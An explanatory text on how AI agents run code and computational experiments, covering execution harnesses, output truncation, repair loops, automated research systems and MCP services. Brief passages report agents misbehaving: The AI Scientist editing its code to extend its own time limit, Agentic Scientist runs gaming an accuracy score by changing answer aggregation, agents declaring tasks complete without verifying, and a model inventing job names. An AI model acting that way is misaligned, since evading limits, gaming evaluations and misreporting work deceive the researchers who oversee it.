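Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a hosted environment where an agent can run code. With one processor, 5 GiB of memory and 5 GiB of disk space, it is closer to a modest laptop than to a research computer. Python is installed, along with common scientific packages such as pandas for tables, SciPy for numerical methods and scikit-learn for machine learning. There is no internet access, so if the chemist's analysis needs a missing package, the agent cannot download it. The environment is deliberately isolated because nobody has reviewed the code before it runs.

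Many researchers instead run a coding agent, such as Claude Code, on their own machine, where it can use whatever they have installed. Claude Code works through a terminal. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, each command runs as a separate process with a limit of two minutes, which the model can raise to ten. If scanning one well takes 20 seconds, scanning a 96-well plate takes 32 minutes, longer than even the raised limit. When a command reaches its limit, Claude Code normally moves it to the background and gives the model the location of the output, so the model can continue with other work.

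Separate processes share files but not variables, so when the dye script ends, the next script has to load spectra.csv again. A persistent interpreter, like a computational notebook, runs one block of code at a time and keeps the variables in memory between blocks. The agent can load a large dataset once, look at it, and fit a curve in the next step. But if the agent corrects an error in the file and not in the copy in memory, its next analysis will use the old numbers.

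In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) replaced the usual tools of two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with a single tool that ran code in a persistent interpreter. Success rates differed by less than three percentage points from those of the same agents with more tools. Compared with the cheapest alternative, the restriction cut costs by 25% for Claude Code on computational tasks and by 20% for Codex on changes to existing software. The cost differences for the other two pairings of agent and task were not statistically significant. Yang and colleagues note that the savings depend on the interpreter keeping its variables between calls.

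Not every system keeps state between programs. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a runtime that starts fresh for every program and has no general file system. In that runtime, a script that measured the plate would have to return everything the agent might need later or send it to an outside tool for storage.

Saving work to files also protects it when the context window fills up. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on real requests to scientific agents, recorded 1,602 runs, 224 of which stopped because the context window was full. Among the runs that ended normally, 47.4% met the benchmark's majority-success criterion, and none of the others did. A larger window does not always prevent this. Two models had the same window of about a million tokens, but one was never cut off and the other was cut off in 52.8% of its runs, because it used up its window on repeated, often failing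 tool calls. *K-Bench* recommends that harnesses save intermediate results so that a run that fills its window does not lose everything.

An agent can save working code as well as data. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* suggests that agents build up a collection of their own functions, such as one that reads files from a particular plate reader. The evidence that this helps is weak so far. When Mak and colleagues encouraged agents that had a shell to write reusable tools and keep them for later tasks, scores did not detectably improve.

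### What the model sees of the output

After a program runs, the model typically receives what the program printed, any error messages, and a return code, which is zero if the program finished normally. The model does not see values that the program calculated but did not print. Harnesses also limit how much output they pass on, so the model may not see everything the program prints. Claude Code passes on up to about 30,000 characters from a successful command. If the output is longer, the model gets a short preview of the beginning and the location of a file with the rest. For a failed command, the limit is about 10,000 characters, taken from the beginning and the end.

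Some harnesses cut the text at a fixed length. The dye plate's spectra, printed in full, would run to about 200,000 characters, and a cut at 6,000 would leave only wells A1 and A2 and most of A3. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured the effect of such a cut in an agent that diagnoses computer faults from records of the operating system's activity. The harness had cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, although the largest prompt took up less than 6% of the context window. What survived in the cut results depended on its position, and one list of data reached the model in 99.3% of calls while the list next to it did so in 4.7%.

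The researchers then ran the agent with and without the cut on faults that stood out clearly in the data. It found the cause in 15 of 15 runs with the cut and 14 of 15 without. But it made 28% more tool calls with the cut, and 43% more when they also reversed the order of the data, because it was reconstructing the missing information in other ways. For faults that leave evidence in only one place, the cut may also reduce accuracy. In one such case, the agent was right in three of six runs without the cut and none of five with it. Sehgal and colleagues acknowledge that this is too few runs to be conclusive.

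When a harness cuts a coding agent's output, adding guidance helps the agent narrow its next request. In *TurnCost* (2026), the agent's next step was a narrower request in 76.9% of cases with guidance, compared with 44.0% without it.

Saving the full output to a file avoids the loss, but the agent may not open the file. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions that required PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water and minerals. PHREEQC writes a long report and can also write selected values to a second file that the user defines. When the report arrived as a file with a table of contents, three GPT models left it unopened in 42% to 60% of runs. They mostly read their own second file instead, which gave the same values with more digits. In one case, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's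 file gave 2.75065. The agent cut off the last digits instead of rounding and chose 2.750.

To rule out differences in the simulations, the researchers stopped GPT-5.2 after a successful simulation and continued the same run with the report either in a file or in its context. It scored 9.4 points lower when the report was in a file. Telling agents to round correctly did not help, but when told to answer from the report, agents that saw the correct value gave it about 99% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely had the problem.

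### The repair loop

Programs often fail on the first attempt, so agents run the code, read the error, edit the code and run it again. Suppose the dye script stops at well C7 with a line number and the message "ValueError: max() arg is an empty sequence", which means the script tried to find the highest value in an empty list. The agent requests the spectrum for C7 alone, finds that the reader returned no data, and edits the script to try each scan twice before marking a well as missing.

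Running the edited script from the top would erase the spectra of the 30 wells already measured, because its second line opens spectra.csv for writing. The agent should change that line to append to the file, and start the loop at C7. An error message shows where a program stopped, but the agent still has to work out what the program had already done.

Wang and colleagues counted error messages among the advantages of code because most software already produces them for human programmers. In the tests by Mak and colleagues, 7.9% of shell commands failed on TheAgentCompany and 4.4% on APEX-Agents. The agent's next call began with the same command after 76% of the failures on TheAgentCompany and 56% of those on APEX-Agents, which suggests that it retried immediately. The figures do not include how many of these retries worked.

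### The arithmetic of long tasks

Repair matters because small failure rates add up. If each step of a task succeeds with probability $p$ and the task has $n$ steps that must all succeed, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^n$. At 95% per step, 20 steps succeed only $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, of the time. If the agent repairs a share $r$ of its failures, the probability becomes

$$\bigl(p + (1-p)\,r\bigr)^n.$$

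If 80% of failures are repaired, each step succeeds 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 99% of the time, and all 20 steps succeed 82% of the time. With 100 steps, the same repairs raise the chance that every step succeeds from 0.6% to 37%.

The formula assumes that steps are independent, but real failures tend to cluster. Suppose half of an agent's tasks use a familiar file format, where each step succeeds 99% of the time, and half use an unfamiliar one, where each step succeeds 91% of the time. The average success rate per step is still 95%. Without any repairs, the agent completes 82% of the 20-step tasks in the familiar format and 15% of those in the unfamiliar one. That is 48% overall, compared with the 36% the formula gives. Failed repairs cluster too, because an agent that has misunderstood a file format is likely to misunderstand it again when it edits the code.

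The loop also starts only when something signals a failure. If the chemist's script reads the wrong column, it finishes normally with a return code of zero, and the agent has no error to repair. Suppose one failure in five is silent in this way and the agent repairs 80% of the rest. All 20 steps then succeed in 70% of runs, but 85% of runs finish without a visible problem, so nearly one in five of those contains a mistake. Checking the results could catch some of these mistakes, but agents often skip it. When Mak and colleagues had a language model classify failed runs on TheAgentCompany, the most common failure with a shell was declaring the task complete without verifying it.

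### When a single call is better

A dedicated tool can be safer than code for a small, error-prone job. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, an agent with only a shell spent ten steps recovering from an error caused by one apostrophe in a note, because the shell treats apostrophes as special characters. The same model finished that step in one call when it had a tool for writing files.

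Direct calls also make sense when the model must judge each result before choosing the next action. In a titration, a chemist adds acid in small amounts and measures the pH after each one. If a fixed rule determines the next amount, a script can follow it. But if the solution unexpectedly turns cloudy, somebody has to decide whether to continue, and a script can respond only to problems its author foresaw. OpenAI recommends direct calls wherever each result should influence the model's next decision. Anthropic similarly found that scripts cost 8% more on short sequential tasks.

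The case for direct calls is strongest when an action cannot be undone. A script that dispenses ten times too much buffer can ruin all 96 wells before the model receives any output. If the model fills one well and checks it first, the same error ruins only one. The repair loop can also repeat steps that already succeeded. If a dispensing script crashes at C7 and the agent reruns it from the beginning, the first 30 wells receive a second dose. OpenAI therefore advises developers to make functions safe to repeat where possible, for example by having the dispenser refuse a well it has already filled. It also recommends direct calls by default for actions that change something or need approval, and says the application should require approval for high-impact actions even when a script makes the call.

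## Running a computational experiment from idea to result

Most of the work in an experiment goes beyond writing, running and repairing a script. The experimenter also has to choose a question, set up the existing method as a baseline, run it and the new method, and decide whether the difference in results is real. Since 2024, researchers have built systems in which agents do all of this. Most of these systems study machine learning, where the whole experiment takes place on a computer.

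### The AI Scientist

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, and its academic partners introduced The AI Scientist in 2024. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, gives a full account of it. The preprint, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), lists the authors in a different order and describes two versions of the system.

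In the first version, a person supplies a template, a working script that trains a model, such as a small language model trained on the works of Shakespeare. The system proposes ideas for changing the script and rates each from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. It also searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and discards ideas too close to published work.

The system then plans up to five experiments for a promising idea. Aider, an open-source coding assistant, edits the script for the first one, and the harness runs it for at most two hours. If the script crashes, Aider receives the code and the error message and tries to fix it, up to four times. The system records the results in a journal, uses the journal to guide the next experiment, and then writes a paper from the journal and the plots. The 2024 system sometimes edited its code to extend its own time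 limit, so such limits should be set in a part of the harness that the agent cannot change.

The experiments run in a fixed order. If the results of the third suggest that the first used the wrong approach, the system does not go back to the first and try a different approach.

### Searching a tree of experiments

The template-free version writes its own starting code and can return to earlier attempts. It stores each attempt as a node in a tree, along with the plan, script, any error message, measurements, figures, and a label of "buggy" or "non-buggy". A node is labeled buggy if its script crashes or if an image-reading model flags a figure as unclear or misleading.

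Imagine a project on recognising crop diseases in photographs. Node A crashes because the photographs have different sizes. Node B runs and labels 71% of them correctly. Node C also runs, but its chart has no legend, so it counts as buggy. The system then chooses several nodes to expand, using a method called best-first search. With a preset probability it picks a buggy node, say A, and Claude Sonnet 4 writes a child node whose script first resizes the photographs. Otherwise it picks a working node, and GPT-4o selects the one that looks most promising based on the measurements, training curves and figures. If it selects B, the child node is an attempt to improve B's script. The new nodes then run in parallel for up to an hour each.

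A project has four stages, each with its own tree. The first ends when a prototype works. The second tunes the hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) until training is stable on at least two datasets. The third investigates the research question. The fourth runs ablations, experiments that remove or change one component to measure how much it contributed. The last two stages end when their budget runs out. After each stage, a model picks one node as the starting point for the next tree, and the system abandons the other branches.

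Some nodes repeat an experiment with a different seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Others calculate the mean and standard deviation of the repeated results. The whole process takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

With the organisers' consent, Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the resulting papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three, which reported a negative result, scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard. People had also selected the most promising outputs at each stage, so one success in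 three overstates how often the system produces an acceptable paper.

### The Agentic Scientist

The Agentic Scientist, which Sakana AI released in October 2026, puts more effort than its predecessor into defining and checking the experiment.

A run starts from a task specification, which contains an initial program that serves as the baseline, a search evaluator that scores every candidate, and rules for what a candidate may change. It can also include a final evaluator, which runs only on the winner of the search. Researchers can write the specification themselves or have agents draft it from a short brief. If agents draft it, an automated judge checks that the two evaluators are independent and use different data. Lange and colleagues report that this drafting by agents works for simple tasks but may fail on larger ones.

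Several workers then carry out research cycles in parallel. In each cycle, an ideation agent reads the task, past attempts and the other workers' conclusions, but is not allowed to run experiments. It must write a falsifiable hypothesis, an ordered plan and a rubric listing the requirements for a valid test. An execution agent then writes variants of the worker's best program, scores them within a fixed budget, and collects evidence for each item on the rubric. Because the hypothesis is written before the experiments run, the execution agent would find it harder to present a lucky result as what it had set out to test.

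A variant replaces the worker's best program only if it is correct and has a higher score. Each worker therefore builds on its own best program. This resembles beam search, which carries forward a few leading candidates instead of a whole tree.

After the search, the system takes the best correct program from any worker and investigates why the program works. The system runs baselines, along with ablations that each change one thing, and can repeat these runs with several seeds. A writing agent then drafts a paper and a map that links each claim to a stored result. In every round of revision, an audit agent compares the paper's numbers and conclusions with the data.

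People still had a lot to correct in the one paper that the team submitted for outside review. The ALIFE 2026 conference accepted the paper, which was about a way of training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method. Researchers had chosen the topic, checked the code and edited the text. They changed a claim that one method "significantly exceeds" another to "performs on par", and removed several citations that did not support the claims they were cited for.

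The system's clearest finding without such help concerned Doc-to-LoRA, an existing method that splits a long document into chunks and turns each chunk into an adapter, a small set of changes to a language model's parameters. The model can then answer questions about the document without having it in the context window, but combining the adapters makes it confuse facts from different chunks. In the test, documents of up to 65,536 tokens contained between one and four named numbers, and the model had to give one of them. Redesigning the network, adding training objectives and merging the adapters in other fixed ways never got accuracy above 51.7%. When the system weighted each adapter by its relevance to the question, accuracy rose to 90.8%, and two changes to how it prepared the text raised it to 98.0%. The documents were artificial, so these changes may work less well on real ones.

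The system also designed an optimiser, a program that searches for the best values for a set of numbers. Lange and colleagues compared it with CMA-ES, a classical optimiser that draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best scorers. The new optimiser starts from a simplified CMA-ES and adds three small neural networks, with 364 parameters in total, that scale its updates by a factor between one half and two. During the search, agents saw its score on one simulated robot, an ant. The researchers then tested it on seven other simulated control tasks with 16 new seeds. Its average final result matched or beat CMA-ES on five of the seven.

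### Searching for a higher score

Other systems skip the hypotheses and papers and search for a program with a better score. Many use evolutionary search, which keeps a population of programs, has a model alter or combine the better ones, scores the new programs and drops the weakest. AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google DeepMind, is the best-known example. According to Harvard Physics' *Links*, a collection of research projects that use agents, AlphaEvolve improved the best known solutions to 20% of more than 50 open mathematical problems. It also found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, which broke a 56-year-old record. Problems like this suit program search well because the evaluator can check exactly whether a solution works.

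The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a much simpler system, autoresearch. An agent edits one file of training code for a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and reads its score. The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not trained on, so lower is better. The evaluation code is in another file, which the agent is not supposed to change.

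Critics object that such an agent may only be tuning settings, which older and cheaper software already does. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested this on autoresearch itself in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*. They extracted 14 hyperparameters from the training code and ran each of nine methods three times, with a different seed and 24 hours of training time for each run. Every method started from a score of about 0.991. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the three runs for some of the methods.

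| Method | What it could change | Best bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur (CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6) | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |
| TPE, a classical tuning method | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | All the training code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | All the training code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 |
| Random choice | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 |
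| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the agents fell short of the best classical methods. It is fairer to say that the strongest agent tied with them, because the gap of 0.0002 is far smaller than the variation between runs. But even a tie supports the objection, since the agent could rewrite anything in the training code and did no better than software that could adjust only 14 settings. The models date from early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

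The researchers suspect that models fail to keep track of what a long series of trials has shown. Two methods built on the mid-sized Qwen model were given the full history, yet 48% and 61% of their trials ran out of memory, compared with 56% for random choice. Centaur, the winning hybrid, leaves this tracking to CMA-ES. On 30% of trials, a language model receives the optimiser's current state and may replace its proposal. *BayesEvolve* (2026) also supports this suspicion, using artificial optimisation problems. After 100 evaluations, a small GPT model with a memory of past experiments had a remaining error of 0.425. The same model with explicit, regularly updated predictions reached 0.195, close to the 0.229 of a classical method that used no language model.

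The objection does not fit every result. Adjusting existing settings would not have made Doc-to-LoRA weight its adapters by the question. In another project, The Agentic Scientist improved a program that trains a language model to solve mathematical problems. Those gains came from combining tuning with several published techniques, though not from a new method. An agent can help most when the baseline has a structural fault, and a well-built script that trains for only five minutes leaves little room to find one.

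### Picking a winner from noisy scores

All of these searches try many variants and keep the best, which makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose an agent tries 100 variants of a training script, none of which is truly better than the original, and each score has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A single variant scores less than $x$ points above the original's true score with probability $\Phi(x/0.5)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. All 100 do so with probability

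$$\Phi(x/0.5)^{100}.$$

This equals one half when $x$ is about 1.23, so in half of such searches the winner looks at least 1.23 points better than the original even though it is no better. The average apparent gain is 1.25 points. It would be 0.77 points with 10 variants and 1.62 with 1,000, so longer searches produce larger false gains.

Usually some variants really are better. Suppose their true gains are also normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation $\tau$, and the noise has a standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, the real part of the winner's apparent gain is then

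$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

If the variants' true scores and the measurement noise both have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best-scoring of 100 variants will appear about 1.77 points better than the average variant, but only half of that gain, about 0.89 points, is real. The search was still worthwhile, but a paper that reports 1.77 points overstates the gain by a factor of about two.

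Averaging four seeds per variant halves the noise, which in the first example cuts the false gain from 1.25 points to 0.63, but it takes four times the compute. Running every variant once and repeating only the leading few takes less. On autoresearch, the three CMA-ES seeds ranged from 0.9741 at best to 0.9829 at worst, so someone who had run only one might have ranked CMA-ES first or behind several of its rivals.

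The particular data in the search evaluator is another source of error, and new seeds do not remove it. If a validation set contains many geometry problems, a variant that suits geometry will score well on it with any seed. The agent also uses these scores to design the next variants, so they fit that set more closely as the search continues. The final evaluator therefore needs data that played no part in the search. The winner's luck does not carry over to such data, so its score there equals its true performance on average. This works only if nobody uses the final scores to choose among several winners, because that would make them search scores too.

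The Agentic Scientist's new optimiser shows how the evaluator used in a search can influence the resulting design. One of the optimiser's mechanisms could not activate in the short neural-network training runs, so it affected only the longer test on the simulated ant, whose score the agents were trying to raise. On that test, all four combinations of model and harness produced optimisers that beat CMA-ES by the search score. None of the three optimisers that Lange and colleagues tested on the other seven tasks was best on all seven.

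Improvements can also carry over to new data. In the project on mathematical problems, the best run raised validation accuracy from about 52.7% to 71.9%. On test data that the agents had never seen, the best programs reached up to 68.0%, compared with 47.8% for the initial program, an improvement of about 20 points. One winning program had such aggressive settings that its training sometimes failed when the researchers repeated it.

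Testing on separate data does not expose every false gain. In one case, the task was to improve a training program, but in two of three runs with one harness, agents changed how the model answered the questions, for instance by taking the most common of several answers to each one. This raises accuracy on any set of questions without improving the training program. The rubric did not forbid it, and the researchers found it only by inspecting the programs by hand.

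An earlier system, CodeScientist, shows that many apparent discoveries can fail closer inspection. In *CODESCIENTIST*, Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) had the system generate about 2,000 ideas about AI agents and virtual environments from recent papers and a library of sample code. An expert chose 50 ideas and added brief comments. The system tried each idea five times, for a total of 250 runs, and began each run with a small pilot experiment. A run cost $4.23 and took 131 minutes on average. Only 41% of the runs finished successfully, and most of the others ran out of debugging attempts or time.

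The system flagged 19 of the 50 ideas as candidate discoveries. Thirteen of these were acceptably sound and new according to at least two of three outside reviewers, who read only the papers. One of the researchers then read the code, repeated experiments with more samples, and rejected seven of the 13. Three of the effects vanished in the larger samples, as would be expected when results are selected for looking strong. In another case, the paper credited an agent's success to a graph of facts that the agent had built and checked, but the code never used the graph and chose actions at random. The six remaining discoveries were all incremental. When the system worked without human help in a pilot test, 100 ideas led to two results that passed internal review.

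### From 5,000 ideas to 21 advances

DeepScientist, a system from Westlake University in China, searched on a much larger scale. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepScientist*, set it to work for about a month on three problems: detecting AI-written text, finding which agent in a team caused a failure, and making language models generate text faster. It started from the best published method for each. Testing every idea would have been too expensive, so a language model first gave each one three scores from 0 to 100, for usefulness ($v_u$), quality ($v_q$) and exploration value ($v_e$). The system then tested the idea with the highest value of

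$$w_u v_u + w_q v_q + \kappa v_e,$$

where the weights $w_u$ and $w_q$ reward ideas that look good and $\kappa$ rewards ideas that would explore unfamiliar ground. Suppose a safe idea has scores of 80, 70 and 20, and an unusual one has 60, 60 and 90. With $w_u = w_q = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, the unusual idea wins by 165 to 160. With $\kappa = 0.2$, the safe one wins by 154 to 138.

In DeepScientist, a coding agent implemented the chosen idea and ran it. If the result beat the baseline, other agents ran ablations, tried new datasets and wrote a paper. The system generated about 5,000 ideas, tested about 1,100 and produced 21 advances, using more than 20,000 GPU hours, or nearly 1,000 per advance.

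The selection step seems to have been necessary. Weng and colleagues also tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each of the three problems, and practically none succeeded. If random ideas succeeded as often as selected ones, about 2% of the time, those 300 tests should have produced around six advances. Experts examined 300 failed trials and attributed about 60% of them to implementation errors. The low yield therefore reflects the coding ability of 2025 models as well as the quality of the ideas, and current models would probably waste fewer trials.

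Some of the advances are more convincing than others. Accuracy at finding the agent at fault rose from 16.67% to 47.46% on one version of the task, which is far too much to be chance. Text generation sped up by only 1.9%, from 190.25 to 193.90 tokens per second, after about 300 trials. A gain that small needs new measurements before anyone relies on it.

Academic groups can rarely test thousands of ideas. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that aims for only one successful improvement to each published paper. It needed about ten ideas per paper, and people filtered out some of them before testing.

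### Keeping a run of days coherent

A search that lasts days produces far more text than a context window can hold, so the agent must work across many sessions and rely on written notes. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) gives a detailed example. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write a Boltzmann solver, a program that predicts the patterns in the afterglow of the Big Bang by calculating how light and matter behaved in the early universe. Cosmologists already have a trusted solver, CLASS, but the new one also had to calculate how its results change with each input, which makes it much faster to fit a model of the universe to observations. Groups with the necessary expertise have spent months to years on solvers of this kind, and Mishra-Sharma was not a specialist in them.

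One file contained the plan and the goal of matching CLASS to within 0.1%. Claude kept a second file as a lab notebook, where it recorded finished tasks, accuracy at each checkpoint, and which approaches had failed and why. For instance, Claude might record that one method had failed to solve the equations and that it had switched to another. Without such notes, Claude would repeat the same failed approaches in later sessions.

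An agent can't tell from notes on what it has done whether the work is correct, so Claude compared its code with CLASS throughout and was told to run the tests before saving each version. It could also return to an earlier saved version. Because models sometimes stop before finishing a long task, Mishra-Sharma recommends using a loop to ask the agent whether it has really finished and send it back to work, up to 20 times in the example given.

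After a few days, the solver agreed with CLASS to within 1% on its main outputs, but it was not accurate enough in every situation. Claude also made mistakes that a specialist would have avoided, such as testing the code for a while with only one set of cosmological parameters, so that it could not detect errors that appeared with others. It also spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted at once.

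The same approach has worked for a longer calculation. In a project described by Harvard Physics, the physicist Matt Schwartz had Claude Code carry out a particle physics calculation that took 102 tasks, 270 sessions and about 36 million tokens, or about 130,000 per session. A tree of text files carried the results from one session to the next.

When several agents work at once, they need a common memory. The Agentic Scientist's workers publish their conclusions at the end of each cycle and read the others' at the start of the next. In a comparison of two workers with and without access to each other's notes, sharing sped up the search, but the final scores did not differ significantly. Two workers matched a single worker's peak score in less than half the time, but four did not improve the result, perhaps because they all pursued similar small improvements.

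The form of the notes matters too. The system in *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) keeps a tree of every trial and a separate record of the evidence for and against each hypothesis, so an agent can see when failures on different branches count against the same idea. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) compared written lessons with retraining the model during the search. The written lessons led to better scores on all five mathematical tasks with all three models. In one set of runs, they also cut computing time, excluding evaluation, by about half.

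A false note can mislead later sessions, which treat it as established. *AUTOSCI* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the current project's working notes from knowledge that later projects will use. Before anything enters either store, a program checks its format and an independent agent checks whether the evidence supports it. Entries that fail go into quarantine.

Even accurate notes can limit a search by steering every new idea towards what has already worked. The Agentic Scientist can archive its history and shared memory at regular intervals and start the next round with only the best program. The agents can then build on that program without reading the reasoning that led to it.

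## Using scientific databases, specialist software and remote services

Karpathy's autoresearch needs only one computer and the files on it. Many other experiments depend on services that other organisations run, such as gene databases or custom DNA synthesis. An agent calls these services much as it calls a local tool, but their owners decide who may use them, how often and at what price.

A geneticist might ask an agent to look up 20,000 human genes in a database at another institute. The database may require an API key, a kind of password that identifies the account. The harness should store the key and add it to each request, because anything in the model's context can end up in a log or in a message to the wrong service. Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has also prohibited clients from using credentials with any login service other than the one that issued them.

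If the database accepts three requests per second, 20,000 separate lookups take nearly two hours. Adding agents will not help if the limit applies to the whole account. Requesting 200 genes at a time, where the service allows it, cuts the job to 100 requests and about half a minute. When a service rejects a request for exceeding its limit, the usual remedy is to wait before retrying and double the wait after each further rejection. The harness should do this automatically, since the models that Xu and Wu tested nearly always stopped after an accurate message about a rate limit.

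Remote services also change. A search that finds 41 related genes in March may find 44 in June, so the agent should save the database's release number with its results. MCP's maintainers now give at least twelve months' notice before they remove a feature of the protocol, but the owner of a tool can still rename an argument without warning. Outages are more dangerous when they don't stop the run. If a script treats a failed request as an empty result, the geneticist will read that a gene has no known relatives when the database was actually offline.

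Some tool calls cost money. Supabase, a database company, plans to have its MCP tools prompt the user to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it.

### Requests that are safe to repeat

Sometimes an agent sends a request and gets no reply, either because the request never reached the service or because the service acted on it and the reply got lost. The agent can safely repeat a gene lookup, but repeating an order for a piece of DNA may result in a second delivery and a second charge.

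Programmers call a request idempotent if making it twice has the same effect as making it once. Suppose the service acts on every order but its reply gets lost with probability $q$, and the harness repeats the order until a reply arrives. The average number of orders placed for each one intended is then

$$\frac{1}{1-q}.$$

If $q$ is 2%, a lab that intends to place 500 orders at $90 each will place about ten extra orders and waste about $900.

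The standard remedy is for the harness to give each intended order its own identifier and send that identifier with every attempt to place the order. If the service receives the same identifier again, it returns the original order instead of placing a new one. If the lab wants the same DNA twice, the second order gets a new identifier. Where a service does not support this, the agent should check the service's list of orders before trying again.

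An MCP server can mark a tool as idempotent, meaning that a client may retry it after a failure. Under Model Context Protocol (2026), clients should assume that a tool with no marks is not idempotent and may be destructive. Many servers don't mark their tools, and clients vary in how strictly they apply these assumptions. The marks are only hints and don't restrict what a tool can do, so a tool marked as read-only can still delete files. A lab that wants to cap its spending therefore needs a limit on the account itself.

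### Long jobs

Some jobs take far longer than a connection can reasonably stay open. *Tasks* (Bansal and Chang, 2025) describes life-science customers of Amazon whose jobs predict drug interactions for large chemical libraries and run for several hours. Under the MCP rules of the time, a client that lost the result could not request it again and had to repeat the whole job.

Some developers had worked around this by splitting a tool into one that starts a job and one that the model calls to check on it. One model made up job names when it had not first listed the real ones. Another agent checked once, reported that it was "waiting" and ended its turn, so nothing more happened until the user wrote again. Repeated checking also uses many tokens. Checking a six-hour job once a minute takes 360 turns, so with a history of 20,000 tokens the model would process 7.2 million tokens.

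MCP's Tasks extension moves the waiting from the model to the harness. Suppose a chemist's agent calls an invented tool, predict_binding, on 200,000 compounds. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server can return a handle instead of a result:

```json
{
  "resultType": "task",
  "taskId": "786512e2-9e0d",
  "status": "working",
  "createdAt": "2026-11-06T18:00:00Z",
  "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-11-06T18:00:00Z",
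  "ttlMs": 86400000,
  "pollIntervalMs": 60000
}
```

The server may do this only if the client has declared support for the extension, and only after storing the task. The client should save the taskId to disk so that it can resume after a crash. It then checks the status once a minute while the model does other work. If the server needs a decision, such as whether to continue after 3,000 compounds have failed to load, the status changes to "input_required" and the client sends the answer. When the job ends, the next status response contains whatever the original call would have returned.

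A task marked "completed" may still contain an error from the tool, for instance because the file of compounds was empty. The server may delete a task 24 hours after its creation, the lifetime set here, so a job that the chemist started on Friday evening could be gone by Monday. The server must acknowledge a request to cancel but need not carry it out, so a paid run may go on costing money.

A university's computing cluster works in much the same way. The agent writes a script that states how much memory and time the job needs and submits it to a queueing program such as Slurm.

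| Step | MCP Tasks | Slurm |
|---|---|---|
| Submit | tools/call | sbatch job.sh |
| Receive a handle | Task ID | Job number, such as 48213 |
| Poll | tasks/get | squeue |
| Collect | Result in the final tasks/get response | Output files on disk |
| Cancel | tasks/cancel | scancel 48213 |

On a cluster, the agent also has to estimate the running time. Slurm stops a job that exceeds its time limit, so an agent that asks for four hours will lose a six-hour simulation unless the script saves its progress. Asking for 48 hours is safer but often means a longer wait in the queue. Finished jobs soon drop out of the list that squeue prints. An agent that finds the list empty may conclude that the job never started and resubmit it, when it should have checked the cluster's records of past jobs. The Model Context Protocol recommends its Tasks feature for wrapping such job systems, so that the harness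 checks on jobs instead of the agent.

The extension does not handle a lost first reply. In Bansal and Chang's original proposal, the client chose the task's ID, so it could check on the job even if the reply never arrived. In the current version, the server chooses the ID and the extension has no method for listing tasks, so a client that misses the reply cannot find its job. A tool that starts a paid run therefore still needs the harness to pass it an identifier as an argument. On a cluster, the agent can give each job a unique name and search for that name before resubmitting.

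### From 18 tools to thousands

*ChemCrow* (2023) was an early demonstration of what specialist software adds to a general model. Bran, Cox and colleagues gave GPT-4 a set of 18 tools, most of them for chemistry, such as programs that plan a synthesis, predict the product of a reaction or check whether a compound is dangerous. The agent planned syntheses of an insect repellent and three catalysts, and an automated laboratory carried them out.

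The researchers compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 without tools, and had both chemists and GPT-4 grade the answers. The chemists preferred ChemCrow, particularly on harder problems, because its chemistry was more often right. The GPT-4 grader tended to rate the answers written without tools higher, because they were fluent and looked complete even when they were wrong. GPT-4 is now an old model, but any grader that lacks the knowledge or tools to check an answer can miss errors, such as a reaction that fails, and favour a fluent wrong answer.

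Current collections are much larger. *From Models to Scientists* (Gao, Zhu and Zitnik, 2025) describes ToolUniverse, which offers more than 600 databases, simulators and machine-learning models. An agent first calls a Tool Finder, which searches by keyword, by similarity of meaning and with a language model. It then sends its request to a Tool Caller, which checks it, runs the tool and returns the result in a standard format. *S1-NexusAgent* (2026), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reports a system with up to thousands of tools. For a question about drug resistance, the system would first rule out whole disciplines, such as astronomy, and then load the few remaining tools that best match the current step.

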